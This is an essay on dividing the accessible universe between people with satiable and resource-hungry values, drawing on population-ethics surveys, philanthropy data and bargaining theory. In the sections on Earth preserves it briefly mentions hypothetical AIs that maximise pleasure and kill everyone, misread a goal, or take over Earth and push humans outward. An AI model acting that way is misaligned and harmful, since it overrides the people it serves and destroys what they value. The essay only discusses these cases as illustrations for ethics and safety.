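Reflection moved people towards the population with more total happiness, but usually by less than a point. Making the population at level 50 ten thousand times larger had even less effect, about a quarter of a point. Even after reflection, participants on average preferred 1,000 people at level 100 to a billion at level 50, although the larger population had 500,000 times as much total happiness. Most participants therefore don't seem to think that a very large number of fairly happy people makes up for a much lower average. But telling people to think hard is a weak test of reflection, and it doesn't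 show what they would conclude after hearing the arguments or discussing them for months.

In other cases, reflection helps remove what looks like a plain mistake. Caviola and colleagues cite a study by Bartels in which participants preferred saving 225 of 300 people to saving 230 of 900, but less strongly when they reflected. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. This is only a correlation, and such people may differ in their values as well as their reasoning.

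#### Training

If people didn't know how to combine probabilities with stakes, teaching them should change their priorities. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, using examples such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. About 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. The training had no detectable effect on how they prioritised extinction against other issues, or on how likely they thought extinction would have to be before it should come first. The training did lower their median estimate of the probability of extinction, from 12% to 5%.

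In another experiment, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority, then answered the same question about extinction. Considering the city first reduced the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But if only expected deaths mattered, even someone who required certainty for the city should require at most about 0.0125% for extinction, because the world has 8,000 times as many people. The exercise had no detectable effect on how participants prioritised extinction against other issues.

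These results could mean that people's priorities reflect values that calculation doesn't change, or that a short lesson wasn't enough for them to apply a new method to an unfamiliar subject. Neither exercise taught people to picture large populations. A more direct test would let participants practise comparing millions with billions, check that they understood the difference, and then repeat the choice between civilisations.

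#### Contradictory answers

People's judgements can also be inconsistent. In the last of the population experiments, participants compared a world of 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with the same world plus 1,000 less happy people. When the added people were at level 10, participants on average preferred the world without them. But when asked in the abstract, the same participants said on average that it is good for new happy people to exist even if they are less happy than the current average.

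The contradiction is more disturbing when it involves suffering. Participants tended to think that adding 1,000 people at −90 to a population of 1,000 people at −100 would improve it, because the average would rise, but in the abstract they said that adding unhappy people is bad. About 27% of participants in the happy version and 35% in the unhappy version favoured the average in the concrete cases but the total when asked in the abstract.

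The abstract answer is probably the better guide for suffering, since it is hard to see what could be good about creating 1,000 people in near-total misery. The answer for happiness is less clear, because someone might knowingly prefer a small society where everyone is ecstatic. Caviola and colleagues didn't show participants the contradiction and ask which answer they wanted to keep. Doing so would help distinguish mistakes from values. If people kept the concrete answer and revised the principle, we would have better reason to treat their preference for a high average as part of their values.

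### How common each shape is

Averages don't show how many people have linear, concave or flat values. The average rating for one billion or ten billion happy people was close to the midpoint, but the standard deviation was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. So people disagreed widely, and many preferred the larger civilisation.

In a survey by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues review, 46% of participants thought a population of "many more" than 10 billion people with excellent lives was better than one of 10 billion. For merely good lives, the figure was 35%. If the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Some participants were worried about overpopulation, so the first two figures may underestimate how many people value additional happy lives.

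The 46% must include people with concave values as well as linear ones, since anyone whose curve is still rising at 10 billion prefers more. In the experiment that added less happy people, between 7% and 16% of participants chose the most extreme rating in favour of the larger total. That rating doesn't measure linearity either, because someone can be certain that a larger population is better without thinking that twice as many people would be twice as good. The evidence supports only the rough conclusion that people are divided on whether more happy lives are better at 10 billion, with large numbers on each side.

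Researchers could use gambles to distinguish the shapes. Suppose participants had to choose between a guaranteed civilisation of one billion happy people and a gamble with some chance of ten billion such people and otherwise nobody. Someone with linear returns would accept a 10% chance, while someone with the square-root curve would require about 32%. If value reached half its ceiling at one million people, the required chance would be about 99.9%. Participants might be cautious or misunderstand the probabilities, so researchers would need to repeat the question with smaller populations and check whether the answers fitted a single curve.

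Even a clear result at 10 billion people would cover only a small part of the relevant range. Common-sense utopia has ten times as many people and fits around one star. Schubert and colleagues described a long and happy future, but didn't say how many people or galaxies it would contain. Forethought suggests that people may underrate larger societies because a bigger population needn't make existing people better off. If so, someone could live in common-sense utopia and notice nothing missing, but that wouldn't show that a billion more such worlds would add nothing.

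## Whether wealth, reflection and competition make values hungrier

Surveys record what people want at today's incomes, after a few minutes' thought. The people who eventually divide the galaxies may be vastly richer, may have thought about their values for much longer, and may come from groups that outgrew their rivals. Any of these differences could make resource-hungry views more common.

### Where the extra money goes

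Getting richer can make someone resource-hungry even if their desires stay the same. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), people want both basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries, and simulated copies of themselves. If a person spends x on basics and y on copies, the value to them is √x + 0.025y, ignoring a third, much weaker desire.

An extra unit spent on basics adds about 1/(2√x), which falls as x grows, while an extra unit spent on copies always adds 0.025. The two are equal when x is 400, so the person spends the first 400 units on basics and the rest on copies.

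| Budget | Spent on basics | Spent on copies | Share spent on copies | Spent on copies if their share is always 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 60% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 | 96% | 500 |
| 1 million | 400 | 999,600 | 99.96% | 50,000 |

Once the budget passes 400, value is 10 plus 0.025 times the budget, so returns are linear. If we replace 0.025 with another weight w, spending on basics stops rising at 1/(4w²). If the desire for copies were a hundred times weaker, it would get nothing until the budget reached 4 million. Such a desire could go unnoticed today and still receive almost all the spending in a much richer future.

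The last column shows a different kind of preference, in which value is 0.95 log x + 0.05 log y, where x is spending on basics and y is spending on copies. An extra unit adds 0.95/x if spent on basics and 0.05/y if spent on copies. These are equal when x is 19 times y, so this person divides any budget in that ratio. Doubling the budget always adds the same amount of value, so wealth doesn't make this person's returns closer to linear.

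Forethought thinks people now behave as if they split their budgets in fixed shares between selfish and moral ends. When people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they rarely spend less on themselves to give more. One possible explanation is that a person's selfish and moral sides strike a bargain in which each controls part of the budget. Even so, Forethought expects very rich people with any linear desires to spend mostly on those.

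Spending alone can't show the shape of someone's returns. A person who values the two goods at x^0.95 × y^0.05 also spends 5% on copies at every budget, but doubling their budget doubles the value they get. Only their choices among gambles would distinguish them from the person with logarithmic returns.

### Which desires would be left

People's wants for themselves usually level off sooner than their concern for others. Forethought accepts that great wealth should therefore raise the share of resources that people use altruistically, but doubts that they will use most of them that way, because some non-altruistic wants may not level off. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want twice as many blissful copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies as an end in itself, or fill them with shrines to themselves.

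If several desires are linear, small differences in their value or cost determine which one gets the whole surplus. Suppose someone values a happy copy of themselves 1% more than an equally happy stranger. The whole surplus goes to copies if both cost the same, but to strangers if strangers cost 2% less. A convex desire can overtake both. Adding z²/10²⁰ to the example, where z is spending on some grand project, doesn't change how an ordinary budget is spent, but almost all of the budget goes to the project once it passes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸.

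A desire to outrank rivals can also lead someone to use all their resources. If two competitors each want more galactic art installations than the other, both could use everything they have to build them.

Longer life is the only one of these desires with much evidence from spending. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), note that Americans spent 5.2% of their resources on health care in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. In their basic model, the value of a lifetime is the number of years lived times the value of each year. The best ratio of health spending to other consumption is the percentage gain in years lived from 1% more health spending, divided by the percentage gain in the value of each year from 1% more consumption. If these gains are 0.2% and 0.8%, the ratio is 1 to 4, so health should get 20% of the budget. If people get richer and the second gain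 falls to 0.3%, health should get 40%.

Hall and Jones projected that the best share of income to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. A simpler explanation than theirs for rising health spending is that medicine developed more expensive treatments. They reply that nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists, and that health spending has taken a growing share of income in almost every advanced country, despite very different insurance systems. But those countries also had access to the same new treatments. The model also depends on health spending continuing to extend life. If nobody could live past 100, health spending would eventually stop rising, and people would spend the extra income on something else.

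### How much the very rich give away

Billionaires' giving is a rough test of whether wealth makes people altruistic. Forethought put their total wealth at around $16 trillion and assumed it earned 5% a year after inflation, or $800 billion. Billionaires gave about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, roughly 6% of that income.

Newer figures for wealth make the percentage smaller. UBS (2026) puts billionaires' wealth at a record $19.7 trillion. A 5% return on that is $985 billion, and $50 billion is about 5% of that return. But billionaires' assets grew by 25% in the year to April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The World Now Has 3,302 Billionaires and They’re Getting Richer*. A 25% rise to $19.7 trillion is a gain of about $3.9 trillion, and $50 billion is 1.3% of that. Giving has probably risen too, so these percentages may be too low.

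American data also show no sign that the richest give the largest share. The 400 richest Americans have given away the equivalent of 4.6% of their wealth over their lifetimes, down from 5% a year earlier, according to a Forbes analysis republished by Graphic Online. About 40% of them have given less than 1%. Among the 12 richest, only Warren Buffett has given away more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. Fortune (2026) reports that only 19 of the 50 largest American donors of 2025 were on the Forbes list of the 400 richest.

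Even the most generous donors' giving can grow more slowly than their wealth. TBS's *America's most generous givers* reports that the lifetime giving of the top 25 donors rose by $34 billion in a year, to $275 billion, but that total was 14% of their combined wealth, the lowest share since 2021.

A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says that giving rates among the wealthy stayed at perhaps 1% or 1.5% a year through two earlier waves of wealth concentration. We would expect a flat rate if people gave fixed shares of their resources. But if the speaker means a percentage of wealth, the wealthy give away 20% to 30% of a 5% return, which is several times Forethought's estimate. The level of giving is therefore quite uncertain, and it also depends on when we count a gift. American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion. They give donors an immediate tax deduction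 and let them choose charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds pay out only about a quarter of their money each year. Yearly giving rates also leave out what people give to charity when they die.

These figures are evidence against the idea that a billion dollars would turn most people into altruists. They are much weaker evidence about people a billion times richer than we are. Suppose someone values x dollars spent on themselves at √x units, and each dollar spent helping strangers at a millionth of a unit. They would give nothing until they had spent $250 billion on themselves, but with $50 trillion they would give away 99.5%.

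Billionaires keep most of the other 94% of their income invested, often in companies they control, rather than spending it on themselves. Some may plan to give it away later, and others may want control or rank for its own sake. Nearly three-quarters of the billionaires in the UBS survey plan to put more money into "moonshot" investments over the next 15 years. These investments can serve altruistic aims, personal ambition or both, but they don't count as giving.

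### What longer reflection might do

Some moral disagreements come from factual mistakes or errors in reasoning, which advanced AI could help people correct. Reflection might also make people take the case for impartiality more seriously, and notice that a ceiling on the value of the universe makes facts about distant parts of it matter. Forethought thinks it plausible that people who reflect with superintelligent help will be much more likely to adopt linear views without discounting. In the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, thinking hard moved participants slightly towards favouring total happiness.

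But reflection could also lead some people to cap value, because they notice the fanaticism of linear views. The philosophers who have thought longest about this choice still disagree, so we can't safely assume that more reflection moves people in one direction.

People may also decline to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. In Forethought's example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, you would no longer see any reason to favour them over a stranger. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. People could use AI advisers in the same way, ruling out any conclusion that conflicts with their religion or their attachment to the Earth. Someone with a satiable ideal could then keep it, no matter how clever the adviser is.

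A third possibility is that reflection makes people's values more varied. Forethought argues that people may agree on goods such as health and wealth today because these goods help with almost any aim, and that their values could move far apart with more reflection. Two people who both became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best. People who accept diminishing returns would also have to choose the exact shape of the curve.

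People can disagree about what is good even if their values have similar returns to resources. If reflection turned everyone into a utilitarian with a different idea of happiness, values would be more varied and hungrier. If it instead left each person with a different ideal of a community on a single planet, values would be just as varied but easy to satisfy.

Even if there are objective moral truths, people might not act on them. The true view might seem so alien that some people would believe it but do nothing about it, and others would avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. If there are no such truths, there is less reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same view. William MacAskill thinks he is much more likely to end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge in their views, and with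 values closer to common sense if they wouldn't.

Even partial conversion to a linear view may be enough to make someone hungry for resources. Suppose reflection persuades a person to give such a view 1% of the weight in their decisions. If they add up the value of their aims, that view could eventually take nearly all their resources. If they instead give each aim a fixed share of the budget equal to its weight, the view will get 1%. How people combine their values could therefore matter more than how much reflection changes those values.

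### Saving, children and expansion

Hungry values could also spread without anyone changing their mind. In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a competition among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future. But almost all of their behaviour has been short-term, because long plans are hard to carry out. Farmers learned to plan a year ahead, and modern organisations can plan a few years ahead. Hanson expects competition to keep favouring longer views until those who care about the distant future, and can plan for it, dominate.

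Saving is the simplest way this could happen. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One spends 4% of its wealth each year and the other spends 1%, so their wealth grows by 1% and 4% a year, respectively. After 100 years, the group that spends less has about 95% of their combined wealth.

This process doesn't seem to have got very far. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson points out that financial returns have long been well above growth rates, which suggests that most people still discount the future. A patient group should have been able to profit from those returns for centuries, though taxes, wars and careless heirs may have stopped many. Hanson also blames the poor quality of long-term plans, since a planner may have had a comfortable career by the time a fifty-year plan fails.

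How long patient people keep saving depends on what they want. A patient community that wants only one valley can stop once the valley is secure, while a patient total utilitarian keeps saving. Among patient people, those with linear returns should therefore accumulate more. But in *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that taking a longer view means paying more attention to rivals and less to what one wants. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can survive for a year but probably not for decades. Similarly, a community that wants little may have to keep growing to protect what it has.

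Attitudes to risk could add to the difference. Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to trade away most of their resources to people with linear returns, who are more willing to accept distant regions that aliens may already occupy. Suppose the choice is between a nearby galaxy and a 20% chance of ten distant ones. Someone with linear returns would value the gamble twice as much as the nearby galaxy, while someone on the square-root curve would value it only 63% as much.

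However, taking risks can wipe people out. Someone with linear returns will stake everything, every time, on a bet with an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it. After ten rounds, they have one chance in 1,024 of having anything left. If 10,000 such people make separate bets, about ten of them will end up with 59,049 times their original wealth. If they all bet the same way on the same events, such as whether aliens are rare, they will probably all be ruined. Selection favours such risk-taking only when the risks are largely independent.

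#### Religious families

Differences in family size can change a population quickly. There were about 5,000 Amish in 1900, and their number has doubled roughly every 20 years since. At that rate they would outnumber the world's present population in less than 300 years. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel have more than six children on average, about three times as many as secular Jewish women. The Shakers, a Christian group that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the 19th century and have almost none today.

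Growth also depends on whether children stay in the group. If couples have six children each, the group will still shrink if fewer than a third of them stay. About 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, but a group that lived among more tempting alternatives might lose many more. Birth rates can also fall. The Hutterites, a Christian group that lives communally, averaged about ten children per woman in the mid-20th century, but their families have become much smaller since.

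These groups are growing because they value children and community, and few of them want galaxies. Selection for large families could therefore produce a population that needs more and more resources even though each member has a satiable ideal.

#### When the division comes early

Expansion into space should favour people who want distant galaxies over people who don't bother to claim them, but it needn't favour people who want expansion for its own sake. A civilisation that wants to create happy people can first spread as fast as possible, then create them once it has claimed its territory. If this plan made it slightly slower, that tiny disadvantage wouldn't have unlimited time to grow into a large one, because the part of the universe it can affect is finite.

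Forethought objects that selection may not have time to work. If people make the main decisions about space soon, and those decisions last, the values that are influential then will keep their share. In the example of the two groups of savers, the patient group has 95% of the wealth after a century but only 57% after ten years. A treaty that divided the galaxies in the tenth year would preserve most of the impatient group's influence.

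In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson discusses the related objection that people will increasingly design their institutions together instead of letting competition shape them. He replies that parties, cities and nations still compete to govern. They do today, but a settlement enforced across all of space might face no competitor. The case for selection is therefore much stronger if no such settlement comes first.

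### What would support each prediction

Each prediction implies something that researchers could look for, although some of the evidence would take generations to arrive.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth shifts spending to the slowest-diminishing desire | The same people spend a rising share on one aim as they get richer | Shares stay constant over large increases in wealth |
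| That desire is altruistic | People give away most of large windfalls | Windfalls go to longer life, copies, ownership or rank |
| Reflection favours linear views | People from many traditions accept gambles for vastly larger populations after months of hearing both sides | They keep their limits, or their answers spread out |
| Selection favours patient and expansive values | Patient groups own a growing share of wealth, returns fall towards growth rates, and children keep their parents' values | Heirs spend the money or change their values, or a lasting division of space comes first |

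The new fortunes from AI companies could provide an early test of the first two predictions. Asterisk reports hopes that their owners will give at a rate of about 10%, compared with 1% to 1.5% for earlier generations. A rate near 10% would suggest that these owners differ from earlier donors, but to show that wealth caused the difference, researchers would need to know how much the same people gave before they were rich.

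## Compromise when one side is satiable

Some people's values may stay satiable however rich they become and however long they reflect. These people may have to divide the galaxies with others who could use all of them. Suppose a community values R galaxies at R/(R + 1), so one galaxy gets it halfway to its maximum, while total utilitarians value each of the 20 billion affectable galaxies equally. If the community received 99 galaxies, it would reach 99% of its maximum, and the utilitarians would lose about five billionths of theirs.

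### What a bargain would give each side

Many other divisions would also leave both sides nearly satisfied, so the parties need a way to choose one. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed measuring each party's gain from the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they reach no bargain. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains. We don't need to know whose gain is larger, because multiplying one party's value function by a constant multiplies every product by that constant and leaves the best agreement unchanged.

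Suppose neither side gets anything without an agreement. If there are N galaxies and Rosa gets R of them, the product is:

R/(R + 1) × (N − R)/N

Giving Rosa one more galaxy raises her value by a fraction of about 1/(R(R + 1)) and lowers Theo's by a fraction of about 1/(N − R). The product of their values is largest when these fractions are equal, which gives R² + 2R = N, or R = √(N + 1) − 1. With 20 billion galaxies, Rosa gets about 141,000, and each side ends up with 99.9993% of its maximum.

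The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival method that gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, produces exactly the same division here. Unequal bargaining power would also make little difference to Rosa. Economists often represent unequal power by raising the weaker party's gain to a smaller power before multiplying the two gains. If Rosa's exponent is a millionth of Theo's, she still gets about 141 galaxies and 99.3% of her maximum.

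What happens without an agreement matters far more.

| Without an agreement | Rosa's galaxies under the Nash solution | Rosa's value | Theo's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 141,000 | 99.9993% | 99.9993% |
| A fair coin toss decides who gets everything | 141,000 | 99.9993% | 99.9993% |
| Each keeps half | 10 billion | Almost 100% | 50% |
| Rosa keeps one galaxy and Theo keeps the rest | 1 | 50% | Almost 100% |

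In the last two rows, each side already owns its galaxies, and moving any of them would make one side worse off. The Nash solution therefore leaves them where they are. Because Rosa is satiable, Theo could raise her from 50% to 99% in the fourth row by giving her only 98 galaxies. But he would get nothing in return, so he has no selfish reason to do it.

### Trading something besides galaxies

After an equal split, Rosa is only one ten-billionth short of her maximum, so more galaxies are almost worthless to her. Theo would have to offer her something other than galaxies for part of her share. Very little could be enough, since she would lose only 1% of her value by keeping 99 galaxies and giving up the rest.

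Theo could offer Rosa safeguards. Suppose her side has a 1% risk of losing everything, perhaps to an accident or an invasion, and he can lower it to 0.9%. She would be better off with this help even if she gave him all but about 990 of her ten billion galaxies in return. Under the Nash solution, she would keep about 3.1 million, and Theo would go from 50% of his maximum to 99.98%.

The two sides could also make a deal that depends on how much there is to divide. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens have already taken every galaxy within reach except one. Under an equal split, Rosa would get either half a galaxy or ten billion, which is worth 0.67 to her on average. If she instead got the whole galaxy when there is only one and 99 galaxies when there are 20 billion, her average would rise to about 0.75. Theo would lose half a galaxy in the first case and almost double his share in the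 second.

Forethought expects different preferences about risk, location, timing and types of natural resources to remain good reasons to trade even in a very advanced society. Some groups might want rocky planets at a comfortable temperature, for example, while others wouldn't care. People would mostly be trading claims to galaxies that nobody had reached. If one side is impatient, the two sides can trade over timing, as in the earlier trade of near stars for distant ones. But most proposals for dividing the universe rely on location, because people who want to live much as they do now usually want to stay near home.

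### Keeping the neighbourhood of Earth

Bostrom suggested one such division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that concludes that morality requires maximizing pleasure. It turns the accessible universe into hedonium, and everyone dies because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom would prefer to set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and animals. By his count, this would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, so nearly all of the possible value would still be achieved.

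Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the fraction is irrelevant because the other galaxies are full of pleasure either way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, where the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to justifying a murder by pointing out that over seven billion other people are still alive. Even so, he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

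On a linear view, Haggstrom is right that the loss is enormous. A programmer who could decide alone and was sure of this view would have no good reason to accept the loss. Someone who has to deal with other people does have a reason, because refusing to share could lead to a conflict in which they lose far more. By Theo's own standard, giving up the Milky Way is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one in 20 billion, and giving up 141,000 galaxies is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about seven in a million.

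In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) generalize the proposal. Earth and its surroundings would remain for humans and other existing life, while the rest of the accessible cosmos would be open to "radical optimization", the rearranging of matter into whatever is best by some chosen standard. They leave open where the boundary should be, which standard to use beyond it, and what should happen on Earth. The preserve could be the Solar System or the whole Milky Way. Staying inside it would hardly change how people live today, since humanity has sent only five probes on course to leave the Solar System.

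Baum and Owe think this arrangement could prevent a war over whether to build such powerful technology, since people who fear that it would replace humans would have a guarantee. They also see it as insurance against mistakes. If an AI misunderstood an instruction to maximise happiness and filled the cosmos with smiley faces, Earth would still have value. They acknowledge that this insurance fails if the same AI also ignores the boundary.

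Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describe a version in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies. They think trade could lead to this result even if one group were much smaller than the other. The common-sense group would have plenty to spare, because its utopia fits around one star and the Milky Way has over a hundred billion. But if the utilitarians were the small group and started with few galaxies, they would need to offer the majority something it still wanted.

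*Stratified Utopia* replaces the single boundary with a series of shells around Earth. The inner shells are for "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, and the outer shells are for "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Life on Earth would be much as it is now, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. People farther out would live for centuries. Virtual worlds would lie beyond them, and the outermost shell might have no conscious beings.

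In one example, there are two regions, one near and one far. The mundane side values the whole near region at 100 and the whole far region at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. If each side starts with half of both regions, each has a total value of 50.5. If the mundane side then trades its half of the far region for the exotic side's half of the near region, each has 100, and neither can gain more without taking something from the other. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both select this division.

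Both sides in this example value each region in proportion to how much of it they have, so neither is satiable. The gains come entirely from their different preferences about location. If both sides valued the near region at 100 and the far one at 1, their combined value would be 101 however the regions were divided, and no trade could help both.

The author of *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such a future at about 5%, by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises.

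| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

This calculation is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, an institution strong enough to arrange an efficient division might also be strong enough to preserve it, so the fourth premise could be more likely if the first is true. In reply to a reader, the author gave a range of 5% to 10% and accepted the criticism that the essay starts with an attractive future and then looks for reasons to expect it.

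### Objections to what happens far away

Rosa's curve applies only if she doesn't care what Theo does with his galaxies. If she does care, even a very weak objection to each one adds up. Suppose each galaxy he uses bothers her by one 20-billionth of the value of her best future. Together, his galaxies would cancel out everything she gets from her own share. She would then be resource-hungry, like someone who wants galaxies left empty to prevent suffering.

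Some people do object to any large-scale use of space. Baum and Owe discuss the view that natural processes have moral value even where nothing is alive, so we should leave the whole cosmos roughly as it is. They are sceptical because turning Earth into a dead planet would be terrible, which suggests that turning dead planets into Earths would be good. This argument is reasonable, but it wouldn't help Theo bargain with someone who still held the view.

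A reader of *Stratified Utopia* raised a harder case, in which one person considers nature a hell of suffering and another considers a life managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the total amount, so they would be more interested in distant resources than in Earth. That is probably true, but it makes the problem worse, because these people would then object to what others do in billions of galaxies. Safeguards against suffering could satisfy them if these required few enough resources.

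The author also proposes firewalls that stop information from reaching the inner shells, so that people there can still find meaning in ordinary life. Firewalls might help people who would find the outer shells unsettling, but they wouldn't resolve a moral objection. If Rosa thinks that Theo is creating miserable minds, keeping this from her doesn't help them. Firewalls would also hide better lives from people who might want them. The author would therefore move people to the outer shells when they die, provided that they would endorse this on reflection.

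### When both sides want Earth

A total utilitarian has no special attachment to Earth but may want to use nearby matter to start expanding quickly. In *Accelerando*, a 2005 novel that Baum and Owe mention, advanced AIs take over Earth and the inner Solar System and push humans outward. But a patient utilitarian should lose little by leaving Earth alone. By Bostrom's earlier estimate, a delay of 10 million years reduces the achievable value by less than 1%, so a delay of a century reduces it by less than 2,000 galaxies' worth.

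People who are attached to Earth may find it harder to share the planet with one another. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* asked whether anyone who wanted to live forever, or to have a mechanical body, would have to leave Earth. The author thought this was a plausible bargain, unless the traditional residents didn't mind having immortal robots as neighbours. But someone can want a mechanical body and still love the place where they grew up. The author also suggested that everyone could have one traditional copy on Earth and millions of copies in space. That would satisfy only people who regard the copy on Earth as themselves, or who don't mind which copy they are.

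A division by region also would not resolve a conflict over a sacred place such as the Temple Mount, because both sides want the same small piece of land.

### Holding a small share

If Rosa kept only 99 galaxies, Theo would control about 200 million times as much as she did. He would gain very little by taking her share, but he might need very few resources to take it. He would benefit from an attack whenever it used up fewer resources than it captured. Stratified Utopia suggests that defence could be much easier than attack, which would make small territories safe, but allows that the reverse could be true.

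If Rosa had to defend herself, she would want far more galaxies than she could enjoy. If she needed 1% of everything to be secure, Theo would have to give up two million times as much as if he gave her 99 galaxies, though he would still keep 99%. He would give up much less under an agreement that both sides trusted. The agreement would also need to protect Rosa from threats, which can be a problem for parties of any size.

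Rosa would need to control what happens in her galaxies as well as own them, because someone else's laws could otherwise restrict how she uses them. Forethought points out that under majority rule, the majority could ban things its members care little about but a minority cares about a great deal. Its example is the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries.

### When values change after the division

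If Rosa's descendants became total utilitarians with a different idea of happiness from Theo's, their 141,000 galaxies would provide only 0.0007% of the value they now wanted. *Stratified Utopia* lists several ways values could shift like this. People might ask an AI to make them as much money as possible, and it would then compete for distant resources that they had never wanted. Or they might learn enough physics from a superintelligent AI to stop thinking of "here" and "now" as special.

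A bargain could take this possibility into account. Suppose again that neither side gets anything without an agreement, and that Rosa gives her descendants' values as much weight as her own. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that they will become linear, the Nash solution gives her about 150,000 galaxies, hardly more than before. Her share stays tiny until the chance passes 50%, and at 60% she gets a sixth of everything. A 10% chance of change therefore barely increases what the other side gives up, but it means Rosa can expect only about 90% of her maximum.

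Theo's side could change too. Baum and Owe consider an expanding civilisation that discovers a better use of matter after settling many galaxies. Replacing the beings in those galaxies would raise the same objection as replacing humans on Earth. They suggest leaving the settled regions alone and using the new method only farther out, which could produce any number of rings around Earth. But this works only while unused galaxies remain.

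If the two sides divided time instead of space, people with mundane values could have the whole universe for the first million years and people with exotic values could have it afterwards. But as *Stratified Utopia* points out, someone would eventually come to turn the first group's descendants into hedonium. People who need only one planet may still want their community to last as long as there are stars.

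The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought observes that people might get most of what they want if they bargain while they are relatively poor, before their satiable wants are met and only linear ones remain. People today don't know what they would value after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a fair process now than once they know which side they are on.

### When satiability makes compromise cheap

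Rosa and Theo can both get almost everything they want if five conditions hold:

- Rosa needs only a small part of what is available. This could be true even if aliens are common. *Stratified Utopia* cites an estimate that humanity would then control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. With 100,000, the Nash solution gives Rosa about 315, and both sides still get 99.7% of their maximum.
- She doesn't mind how Theo uses the rest, or would be content with safeguards that cost him little.
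- Theo can do without the particular places she wants.
- They bargain before anyone owns most of the galaxies, or the side that wants more of them has something else to offer.
- Rosa can rely on keeping her share, and her side's values are unlikely to become much hungrier.

If only the fourth condition fails, Theo may have no selfish reason to share, but he would still give up very little by sharing. For this reason, Forethought recommends giving easily satisfied views a small fraction of all resources. Theo could give 99 galaxies to each of a million communities like Rosa's and still have 99.5% of everything.

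## Compromise when both sides want everything

Two total utilitarians who want different things have much less to offer each other than Rosa and Theo did. Suppose Theo's rival is Nina, who disagrees with him about which experiences are best. Each considers the other's use of a galaxy worthless, and both value all 20 billion galaxies equally. If Theo gets a share s of them, his value is s and Nina's is 1 − s. These always add up to 1, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

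Moral trades usually work because each side gives up something it cares little about. In *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015), Paul gives up meat, which is a small sacrifice for him, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Theo and Nina have no such small sacrifices to offer. Swapping one galaxy for another changes nothing, and because their returns are linear, a lottery doesn't help either.

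This result depends on both sides valuing the same galaxies equally. If one side needed planets for their iron and carbon and the other needed stars for energy, as in an example from Tomasik, they could trade just as people who prefer different regions can. They could also trade if they valued resources most in different circumstances. Suppose Theo would value every galaxy ten times as much if some disputed moral claim were true, and Nina would do so if it were false. Both think the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If all the galaxies together are worth 1 to each side in its less favourable case and 10 in the other, an equal split gives each an expected value of 2.75. If Theo instead gets everything when the claim is true and Nina gets everything when it is false, each has an expected value of 5. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that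 advanced AI could judge such questions, provided both sides trusted it.

### The cost of fighting

Even if they have nothing to exchange, Theo and Nina both gain by not fighting, like the two states in Fearon's example. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a fight that destroys 20% of all resources. Each can expect 40% from fighting but would get 50% from an equal split. The surplus from their bargain is the 20% that fighting would destroy.

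Tomasik argues that rivals should estimate each side's chance of winning and divide the prize accordingly. Two equally matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid injury. He accepts that this means "might makes right", because a compromise has to give more to the side more likely to win.

If Theo's chance of winning were 80%, the contest would be worth 64% of everything to him and 16% to Nina. An 80–20 division would be better for both than the contest, but the Nash bargaining solution shares the surplus equally, which gives Theo 74% and Nina 26%. Nina gets more than her chance of winning because Theo would lose four times as much as she would from the destruction, on average.

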